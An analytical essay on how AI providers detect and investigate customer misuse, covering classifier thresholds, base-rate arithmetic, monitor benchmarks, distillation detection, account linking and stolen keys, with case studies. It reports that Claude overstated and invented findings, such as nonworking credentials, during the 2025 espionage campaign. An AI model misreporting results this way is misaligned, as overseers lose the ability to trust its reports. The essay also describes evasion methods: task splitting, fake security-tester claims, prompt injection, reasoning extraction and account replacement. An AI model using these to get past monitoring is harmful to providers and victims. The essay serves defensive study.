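A provider needs to examine content to catch a customer who asks one dangerous question a week, because volume tests can't. Shah and colleagues list three ways to do this: classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, methods that use the model's internal activations, and manual audits. A classifier might score each exchange from 0 to 1, and the provider flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent requests.

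A provider can soften this trade-off by using two classifiers with different thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's work on such a system, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a classifier that needs little computing power screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent of the traffic to a second, more accurate one. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from the company's own tests, and the second's to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses a little computing time and the customer never notices it.

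The final version of the system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses a linear probe as its first screen, a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced. The paper reports that this system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the first generation. Anthropic gave one figure for all of this traffic, so we can't compare the rates for API customers and consumers.

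Even a rate of 0.05 percent regularly produces false flags for a busy customer. At that rate, the travel company's 20,000 daily requests would produce 10 false flags on an ordinary day, and the 140,000 on the night of the spike would produce 70. A rule that sends any account with more than 30 flags a day to an analyst would therefore catch the company simply because it had so many requests.

A better rule compares the flags with the number of requests. If false flags occurred at random, the count on a day with 10 expected flags would typically vary by about 3 either way (the square root of 10), so 30 flags in 20,000 requests would be very unlikely to be chance. The same 20 extra flags would stand out much less on the busy night, when they would raise the total from 70 to 90 and the expected variation is about 8. A large volume of harmless traffic can therefore hide a small amount of harmful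 traffic, and a provider has reason to act on a single high score for the most serious subjects.

Some customers trigger more false flags than others, however. A company that sells biology lessons will consistently set off a biological-weapons classifier more often than one that books hotels, for innocent reasons. The fair comparison is again with the customer's own past flag rate or with that of similar companies.

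Volume and content together can also suggest why usage changed. If usage rises sevenfold and the proportion of flagged requests stays the same, a product launch is more plausible than an attack. If usage is steady and the proportion jumps, one end user may be responsible, and the safety identifiers can show which one.

OpenAI introduced an account-level rule of this kind with GPT-5, when it began to sort requests by risk and act against organisations that repeatedly reached the high-risk thresholds. The organisation first gets an error and a warning email, and can lose access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. If the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual end user instead, which it currently describes doing for suspicious biological or chemical activity. Because the rule depends on repeated high-risk requests, one request wrongly classified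 as high-risk should not endanger the travel company's account.

### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

Suppose a provider has 500,000 customers, of whom 100 are misusing its models. Its detector flags 90 percent of misusers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 of the 100 misusers and about 5,000 of the 499,900 innocent customers. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged customers are misusing the models, although most people would call this a good detector. Innocent customers outnumber misusers so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

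To make half its flags correct, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02 percent. The provider can instead add a second stage. Suppose the second stage flags 80 percent of the misusers it examines and 2 percent of the innocent customers:

| | Misusers | Innocent customers |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100 | 499,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 5,000 |
| Flagged by both stages | 72 | about 100 |

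An analyst now has 172 cases to examine instead of about 5,090, and roughly two in five involve actual misusers. But the two stages miss 28 misusers, 10 at the first and 18 at the second. Before any test, the odds that a given customer is a misuser are 1 to 4,999. The first stage multiplies those odds by 90 (90 percent divided by 1 percent) and the second by 40, which brings them to about 1 to 1.4 for a customer flagged by both.

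This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that an innocent customer who fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent customer to fail the second. That is often false. For example, a security-testing company writes about attacks all day, so two classifiers that process the same prompts may both flag it. If the second stage wrongly flagged 30 percent of the innocent customers who reached it, 1,500 would remain and only about one flagged customer in 22 would be guilty. In the worst case, the second stage would clear nobody, because a 2 percent error rate across all customers allows about 10,000 false flags, enough to include every innocent customer the first stage flagged.

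Dependence between the two stages affects misusers much less than innocent customers. If the misusers who are obvious to one stage are also obvious to the other, as many as 80 of 100 could be caught. In the least favourable case, 70 would be. The provider's main reason to want independent stages is therefore to protect innocent customers.

A second check can be more independent of the first if it uses different kinds of evidence. After a content classifier flags an account, for example, checking its payment details and network addresses adds information that the prompts don't contain. Combining two methods of examining content can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes on the model's activations and separate classifiers that read the text appeared to pick up complementary signals, and were more robust together than either was alone.

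A provider also has to specify the period that the error rate covers. If the 1 percent applies to each customer each day, and the days are independent, the provider will flag about 97 percent of innocent customers at least once in a year. A provider that tests continuously needs a far lower daily rate, or a rule that ignores isolated flags.

### How well published monitors perform

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. Much of the published evidence comes from such benchmarks. They can show which monitor designs work better, but a monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) will usually be far lower in real use.

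*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector of the same name for misuse that someone has split into harmless-looking parts and spread over separate sessions. Experts first listed the components that each type of attack requires. A language model then reads the answers from each session and records any components they contain. The detector keeps a permanent record for each user and flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so a user can't dilute it with innocent traffic.

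Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, a mix of real ChatGPT conversations and generated attacks. For the detector that analysed each session separately, 96.2 percent of flags were correct, but it found only 44.6 percent of the attacks. Adding up evidence over time helped. A detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history found 72 percent, and the third detector, Magnet, found 75 percent. However, Magnet detects only attacks that experts have described in advance, and the test assumed that an attacker uses only one user ID. For an API customer with many end users, such a system would also need reliable safety identifiers.

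The detector's precision would be far lower than 96.2 percent on real traffic. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If that means half the scenarios were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.8 percent of the innocent ones. Among the 500,000 customers above, it would flag 45 misusers and about 8,800 innocent customers, so about half a percent of its flags would be correct.

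Some newer monitors work while the model is still answering. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on over a million labelled pieces of agents' work. It reads the activations of their company's model at every token. The classifier found 93.1 percent of the harmful pieces in their test, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, found 72.7 percent. These detection rates allow for wrongly flagging up to 5 percent of harmless traces (records of an agent's work). That is tolerable for a first stage that passes cases to a better one, but far too many for human review or automatic bans. In one setup, the classifier slowed the model's output by 0.6 percent but needed an additional graphics processor.

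For agents, the timing of a flag also matters because a provider can't recall data that an agent has already stolen. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Some contained harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests. Others contained prompt injections, in which a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a tool's output hijacks the agent. The monitors were scored on how well they separated harmful from harmless transcripts, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best monitors judged what the agent did, and scored 0.95 for split tasks and 0.99 for injections. Monitors that judged only the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injections.

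The results were worse when Pramod and colleagues counted a detection only if the first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete. All the monitors did poorly on the split tasks by this measure. A late flag can still lead a provider to the right account, but it won't prevent the harm. The injection cases raise a different problem for customer review because the customer whose agent misbehaves may be a victim of the attack.

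For distillation, a provider can examine a large group of requests at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, converted queries into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far a window of 1,500 incoming queries differed from samples of normal traffic. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is based on average similarities:

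difference = similarity within the new window + similarity within normal traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the terms roughly cancel. The alarm threshold came from comparing normal samples with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of normal windows and caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7 percent of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59 percent when a twentieth (75 queries) were.

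The window can span many accounts, so this approach could reveal a campaign even if no single account stands out. The proxy networks Anthropic described mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and the approach would be less useful against them if they kept the share of distillation low enough. The normal queries in the test also came from public datasets, such as film reviews and quiz questions, which are much tidier than a provider's real traffic. An honest customer with an unusual business would also look different from the rest.

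Evidence from deployed systems is thinner, and most of it comes from the companies that run them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that its researchers had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitors and that no public evaluation of them existed. Anthropic has since published more about its weapons classifiers, reporting that people paid or assigned to break the system spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence that the weapons classifiers are hard to evade, but it doesn't show what share of real misusers they catch, and it offers little evidence about fraud or hacking.

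Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on that work, described a two-stage classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. It also reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. But Anthropic had changed its products at the same time to make the model's reasoning harder to extract, so the reduction can't be attributed to detection alone. The company can also measure only the harvesting it knows about.

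A provider cannot count the misusers that its software never flags, but leads from other sources can expose some of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources alongside its detection tools. When a partner reports an account that the software had passed as normal, the provider knows that the software missed it and can adjust its thresholds.

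## Investigating a flagged account and the accounts linked to it

Once software or an outside partner has flagged an account, the provider has to work out what the customer was doing. For most accounts, this process is probably fully automated. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a combined total of 11.4 million banned consumer and API accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken roughly a thousand people working full time for the whole half-year. Anthropic did not say what share of the bans a person reviewed.

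People can investigate only a small share of cases, so the provider has to choose which ones. At an hour each, one analyst would need more than four weeks to investigate the 172 customers flagged by both stages in the earlier example, while an AI agent can steal a database in an afternoon. The analyst therefore ranks cases by how much harm they might involve and how much damage a delay could do. A suspected reseller can usually wait until Monday, but a suspected break-in needs review over the weekend.

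The customer's identity can also raise a case's priority, though it is weak evidence of harm. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". The investigators found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### From the least intrusive evidence to the prompts

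An analyst should begin with records that expose little of the customer's work. Billing records come first, since the provider already uses them, and they may show a new card or a string of failed payments. Metadata then shows which API key sent the requests, from which addresses and to which models. Classifier results add the kind of risk and the number of flags without revealing the text. If doubt remains, a model can summarise the requests ("hotel descriptions in German"), and the analyst can then open a few selected prompts. A flag for nerve agents justifies skipping most of these steps. If the customer has zero data retention, the review has to stop before the prompts because the provider doesn't keep them.

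An analyst can narrow down the cause of the travel company's jump from 20,000 requests to 140,000 without reading the requests. Suppose the analyst starts with the probabilities in the table below, based on experience, and then finds that most of the extra requests came from addresses the company had never used, while its usual traffic continued. Suppose also that a product launch would produce this pattern 5 percent of the time, a programming error 1 percent, a stolen key 80 percent, and resale or data collection 20 percent. The middle column shows each starting probability multiplied by the matching figure, then rescaled so that the results add up to 100 percent.

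| Explanation | At the start | After the new addresses | After the new model and missing identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or good press | 60% | 24% | 2% |
| Programming error | 25% | 2% | under 1% |
| Stolen key | 10% | 65% | 88% |
| Resale or data collection | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The last column adds a second finding, that the extra requests went to a model the app had never called and carried no safety identifiers. The assumed probability of this finding is 5 percent if the cause is a launch or an error, 70 percent if it is a stolen key, and 60 percent if it is resale. The provider now has good reason to contact the company about its key, without anyone having read a traveller's question.

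The method's weakness is that an explanation missing from the list can never gain probability. For example, the company might have hired a contractor to rebuild its app, and the contractor would also work from new addresses, try a new model and forget the identifiers. This is a good reason for a person to take over before the provider does anything drastic to a paying business, because a person can notice that the list is incomplete or call the company.

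Reading the prompts doesn't always settle a case. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges to users. The studio's developer documentation was more revealing, because it described a component that activated only while an app store was reviewing the app. An investigator had to look at the whole operation, including the accounts of the studio's employees, to recognise the fraud.

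### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

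The operators had divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. An investigator has to take that claim seriously, because real testing firms send similar requests. But a real firm has its client's permission, which an investigator can confirm with the client. The thirty targets were in several countries and included government agencies, which would be an unusual set of clients for one small team.

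Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. It doesn't say when the attack began, so we can't tell how long it went undetected. Two of the clues it describes would be visible in metadata. At the peak, the accounts sent several requests a second, too many for a person at a keyboard. The model also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. A company using Claude to index its own archive would produce both patterns too, so these clues couldn't prove espionage without the content of the exchanges.

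During the ten-day inquiry, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and coordinated with the authorities. Banning accounts one at a time warns the operators, who may switch to accounts the provider hasn't found. But leaving the accounts open to learn more would have let the thefts continue.

During the attacks, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. Its report of a successful break-in was therefore not proof of one, so the investigators had to validate the intrusions separately. They also used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the inquiry. That is probably the only way to get through so much material in ten days, but Anthropic did not explain how it checked Claude's conclusions.

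Anthropic published the case on 13 November, about two months after noticing it. The next day it corrected its shorter write-up, which had given the rate as thousands of requests per second. The attack had made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the error overstated its speed by a factor of perhaps a thousand.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given outsiders nothing to check. Anthropic named no victims and listed no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would have let other defenders search for the same group. It also gave no evidence for its "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and no method for its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since victims may want privacy and a full account would show the attackers how Anthropic caught them.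 Still, the public has to take the central claims on trust. Anthropic later published the domains, a network address and the app package names in the dating-app case, which suggests that it could have disclosed more here.

### Distillation spread over thousands of accounts

In the espionage case, investigators started with an attack and looked for the accounts behind it. In a distillation case, investigators may have no obviously harmful request to start from.

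Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed on 23 February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000 (less than 1 percent) to DeepSeek. For each company, Anthropic had to establish that a set of accounts belonged together and then identify who was behind them.

Anthropic took the shared payment methods and synchronised timing of DeepSeek's accounts as a sign of load balancing, in which software sends each new request to whichever account has spare capacity. This speeds up the work and keeps any one account from standing out, but it also makes usage rise and fall together across the accounts, which rarely happens with unrelated businesses. An investigator first has to rule out other shared causes, such as an outage at the provider, which stops traffic from every account at once.

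Repeated prompts can also link accounts. In a later campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, software inserted the same instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A provider can convert the opening lines of each request into a short code and count how many accounts share each code, without anyone reading the text. Here too, a match can be innocent, because popular programming tools attach the same long instructions to the requests of thousands of unrelated users.

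Anthropic linked the accounts to companies mostly through request metadata. It traced one set of accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched another to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other AI firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata seems strong evidence that employees of these companies used the accounts. It is weaker evidence that the companies decided to do this, particularly for DeepSeek, where a few researchers acting alone could have produced the 150,000 exchanges, though shared payment and coordinated timing make that less likely. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot judge how close the matches were.

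A single account could also look unremarkable in later campaigns, as the averages in this table show. The averages are calculated from figures that Anthropic released in June and September 2026.

| Campaign, as Anthropic attributed it | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, spring | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
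| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Zhipu, cleaning of extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |

A Moonshot account sending six requests a day would pass for someone trying out a hobby project.

The Alibaba figures also show how a count can change during an inquiry. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the spring total, for 22 April to 5 June, which Anthropic had reported in a letter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* names the recipients as Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the US Senate's banking committee. In September Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. Both totals can be right if traffic grew to more than two million exchanges a day after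 5 June, and the busiest day shows that it could. Investigators may also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba once they knew what to look for. Growth would mean that Anthropic's countermeasures were failing, while better attribution would mean that its investigators were improving.

### Replies, doubts and the October follow-up

Anthropic's February post accusing the three companies included no replies from them, so it gives only one side. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on an American government memo about the subject addressed the politics more than the evidence. It argued that the United States wants access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, to keep serving American interests.

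Other doubts concern how unusual or important the conduct was. Distillation is a standard way to train models, and Fortune (2026) asked where ordinary industry practice begins. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* noted that some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Google's Gemini model. It mainly asked how much performance Chinese companies gain from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show this, since 150,000 well-chosen answers could be more useful than millions of careless ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector.

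Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that the company was asking the government for protection against large-scale distillation by Alibaba and other Chinese firms, which existing export controls don't cover. That gives Anthropic a reason to describe the threat as large. The accusations may still be true, and others have made similar ones. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, five of which are among the seven in Anthropic's September report. This agreement is some evidence for the accusations, but weaker evidence than a separate inquiry would provide, because Anthropic had been sharing its technical indicators with the authorities since at least February.

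On 30 September, OpenAI reported a distillation campaign against its own models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the earliest activity dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally keeps hidden, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Because the requests came through the normal interface, ordinary intrusion detection would have been little use.

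The October follow-up reported a drop of 90 to 99 percent in harvested data. Anthropic had applied the same lesson and made the data less useful to take. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the drop was in reasoning tokens, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. A distiller who wants only the final answers might therefore have lost much less.

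Distillers want a model's reasoning most, and 许 reported an Anthropic test that suggests why. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The gap supports Anthropic's decision to protect the reasoning, but the second score shows that summaries are still useful to distillers.

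Several of the new measures apply to everyone, so investigators don't have to identify offenders first. In Claude's newest models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation that precedes the model's reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand. When such a safeguard blocks a harmless request, the customer still pays. Some developers also had to update their software.

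Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. Distillers who use valid payment methods are paying customers, so a provider that investigates less earns more in the short run. It may lose more in the long run if a distiller copies its model.

### When the paying customer is the victim

When an API key has been stolen, the flagged account belongs to a genuine customer and someone else is responsible for the misuse. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole companies' AI keys while breaking into those companies' software suppliers. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

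The best-documented case concerns Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, got into the accounts, altered the AI services there and resold access, with instructions for producing prohibited images. Many of the images were sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The *Storm-2139* entry in Malpedia, a reference database on malicious software, adds that the group systematically harvested authentication tokens from American companies.

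When keys are stolen from several honest companies, a provider can't link the accounts by payment method or owner, so it has to look at where the requests come from. Storm-2139 used a reverse proxy, a server that accepted its clients' requests and passed them on under a stolen key. When one server sends requests under the keys of several unrelated companies, the most likely explanation is theft, though a software supplier that serves all of them would look the same. If the keys were stolen, the provider can replace them rather than close the accounts, which cuts off the thief without punishing the victims.

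Replacing a key doesn't reveal who stole it. TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* reported that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and announced the case on 10 January 2025. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reported that Microsoft also had a code repository taken offline. Microsoft said the disruption had allowed it to investigate further, according to The Record.

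By 27 February Microsoft had named four men, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. In its amended complaint, Microsoft tied the Iranian defendant to the scheme through his control of a web page, code repositories, and stolen Azure keys together with other customers' login data. This is better evidence than a shared network address because few people can control all of these at once. The link remains an allegation in a civil suit, not a court finding.

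Some of the leads came from the group itself. After the seizure, its members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and one post claimed that the Iranian had leaked his own name on two programming sites. Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One message described a proxy with over 3,500 users and a theft that might have cost millions. Such tips can lead an investigator to evidence, but the people who sent them had reason to exaggerate someone else's part. Microsoft took the quarrelling as a sign that legal action deters such crime. The company published no figures on whether the theft of keys fell afterwards.

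Few investigations can justify a lawsuit with a court order. Microsoft took about two months to identify unnamed defendants, with a specialised legal unit and a judge's help. A provider dealing with a single stolen key will normally replace it and never learn who took it.

### What links accounts, and what only seems to

Accounts run by the same person or group may share a payment card, device, recovery address, registration pattern, network address or daily schedule, but strangers can also have any of these in common. Everyone at a university may reach the internet through a handful of network addresses, and customers of the same cloud host share a range of them. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections, so the address in the provider's log belongs to a household that may know nothing about the traffic.

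Coincidences also become common when a provider compares every customer with every other customer. The 500,000 customers in the earlier example form about 125 billion pairs. If two unrelated customers share some trace only once in a million pairs, the provider finds about 125,000 false links. Requiring two independent traces, each that rare, reduces the expected number of false links to about 0.125. But traces are often dependent. For example, a proxy service may supply its clients with both addresses and virtual cards, so two unrelated clients can match on both.

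Following links from account to account multiplies the problem. At one false link per million pairs, each customer has half a false link on average, and most chains end after a step or two. At three per million, each customer has 1.5. The chains then run into each other, and the share S of customers who end up in the largest cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−1.5 × S)

which gives S ≈ 0.58. About 290,000 of the 500,000 customers would be connected to one another through nothing but chance. (The formula assumes that false links fall at random. Real ones bunch around shared networks, so the numbers would differ.) If the cluster contained one genuine fraud ring, every customer in it would be "linked" to the fraud. A provider should therefore weigh each link separately and give less weight to an account that it reached only through several others.

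Links between a reseller's accounts are real but misleading, because the reseller controls the accounts while customers write the requests. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account with a randomly generated email address. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour on the grant application and the others had sent their own requests, so it would have been wrong to attribute the whole record to one person.

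A single account can also mix requests from different companies. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One was an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise, whose requests contained live credentials from several companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved, but an analyst reading that account might easily have concluded that the engineer was evading Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

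The NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators, services that offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically obscure information about the user. When a request comes through an aggregator, the model provider's own logs can't identify who wrote it. The provider would need the aggregator's records, which the aggregator may not have kept or may be unwilling to share.

A reseller's ownership can be just as hard to trace. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it, in order to collect users' exchanges with American models. One reason it gives is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. This alone is weak evidence, because any reseller whose customers can't buy American models directly might offer only those. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another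 Chinese AI company, bought recorded exchanges from data vendors. SenseTime didn't need an account to get those exchanges, so a provider that tried to trace them to an account would find only the people whose conversations had been sold.

Attribution to a government is even less certain. Investigators used to treat technical skill as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable sign, since AI lets a lone criminal run operations that once required a team. For a suspected Russian espionage group, Anthropic's September report cites the choice of targets, the methods, an operator who spoke Russian, and agreement with earlier public reports. These all point to Russia, but a careful impostor could imitate the methods, and agreement with earlier reports adds little if the investigators had those reports in mind when they interpreted the evidence.

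### Why banned accounts come back

Banning an account does not stop its operators from using others. Anthropic calls the networks behind many distillation campaigns "hydra clusters" because the operators replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The American agencies report that some companies automatically switch routes whenever a provider blocks one.

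Simple arithmetic shows what a provider can gain by banning faster. In a steady state,

accounts in use = accounts opened per day × average life of an account in days

A network that opens 1,000 accounts a day and keeps each for 20 days has 20,000 in use at a time. If the provider cuts their average life to two hours, a twelfth of a day, opening 1,000 a day keeps only about 83 in use. To get back to 20,000, the network would have to open 240,000 accounts a day, each with an email address and a working card. The speed of Anthropic's bans may therefore matter more than the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic reported banning only some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, however, and the average could be much longer.

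Banning an account quickly can hamper the investigation. An operator who loses an account within minutes of trying something new learns what triggered the ban, and the provider loses the chance to see which other accounts behave in the same way. In its September report, Anthropic said that it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against the whole operation. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, which let it observe distillation from data collection to the release of the finished model. MiniMax presumably went on collecting answers in the meantime. Anthropic could accept that loss because the answers were its own, whereas in the espionage case waiting would have harmed the organisations whose data the attackers were stealing.

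Identity checks can slow this replacement. Anthropic's systems can require a check when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. But an operator can also change models or providers. Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai, first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because of the safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which Zhipu's staff considered less well protected.

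## Asking the customer to explain the usage

Sometimes an investigation can't explain a customer's usage from the provider's records, but the customer could explain it in one email. The travel company would know, for example, if its new traffic came from a contractor who is rebuilding the app. Asking takes an analyst a few minutes, and a good answer can close the case without anyone reading a traveller's requests.

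If a thief has the company's key, the provider's email alerts the company, which may not have noticed the theft and has to put a new key into its software. If one traveller is writing phishing emails, the company can look up who that is and close the account, whereas the provider sees at most an identifier.

### What to ask, and which answers can be checked

The form OpenAI once used to review apps before launch is still a good guide to the questions a provider should ask. It covered the app's purpose, users, volume of use and safeguards, such as rate limits, content filters and human review. Applicants also had to send a video of the app handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. For security work, a provider should also ask who authorised the test.

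| Question | What the provider can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What is the app for? | Whether the live app and the requests fit the description | What happens to the answers afterwards |
| Who are the end users? | Whether the app requires a login, and how many safety identifiers it sends | Whether each identifier belongs to a real person |
| How much use do you expect? | Whether later traffic matches | The reason for the forecast |
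| How do you prevent misuse? | How the live app responds to a bad request | Whether staff act on complaints |
| Who authorised this security test? | Whether the owner of the target system confirms it | Whether the testers will stay within the agreed limits |

An unannounced test of the live app is better evidence than a video, which the customer can rehearse. To confirm a security test with its target, the provider should find the target's contact details itself, because a dishonest customer could supply a friend's phone number. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to be testing defences. If the provider had asked for the client's name, the group would have had to invent one or name a victim.

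If a provider asks "Did a newspaper article cause this?", a reseller can use the article as an excuse. An open question such as "What changed on Tuesday night?" leaves the customer to supply the explanation.

Customers can explain a good deal about their usage without revealing secrets. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells customers whose authorised work keeps getting blocked to send the safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with sensitive details removed.

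### Two spikes, the same questions

Suppose good press did cause the travel company's jump from 20,000 requests to 140,000. The table compares the company's imagined answers with a real case. In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours* (2026), a small South Korean company described how someone had used one of its old Google keys to run up about $67,000 in charges for Gemini, Google's AI model.

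| Question | Travel company | South Korean company |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A newspaper praised the app yesterday | Nothing that the company knew of |
| Who is sending the requests? | About 15,000 new travellers | Strangers, since the company's software never used Gemini |
| How much use do you expect? | Double the usual amount for a week, then less | None |
| How do you prevent misuse? | A login, and 20 requests a day for each traveller | The key had no restrictions |
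| What supports the answer? | The article, and 15,000 new identifiers with eight requests each | No Gemini use in the previous 30 days, and traffic mainly from Dallas, where the company had no servers |

The travel company's figures of 15,000 travellers and eight requests each account for exactly the 120,000 extra requests. A reseller could invent the identifiers, but would find it harder to fake the newspaper article. The provider can accept the explanation and check a week later whether traffic has fallen as predicted.

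Waiting for an answer would have been expensive in the South Korean case. Requests peaked at 931 a second, a rate at which the travel company's requests for a whole busy night would take two and a half minutes. The victim said the attack lasted 19 hours, but the start and end times it gave are about 30 hours apart, so the charges grew by between $2,200 and $3,500 an hour. The attack began at about 2:25 on a Saturday morning in Korea. If Google had emailed a question at once and waited eight hours for a reply, the bill would have grown by $18,000 to $28,000 in that time.

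Pausing Gemini before asking about the usage wouldn't have harmed the company, since it didn't use Gemini. A Mexican developer whose usual bill was $180 a month asked for this kind of pause after a thief ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*.

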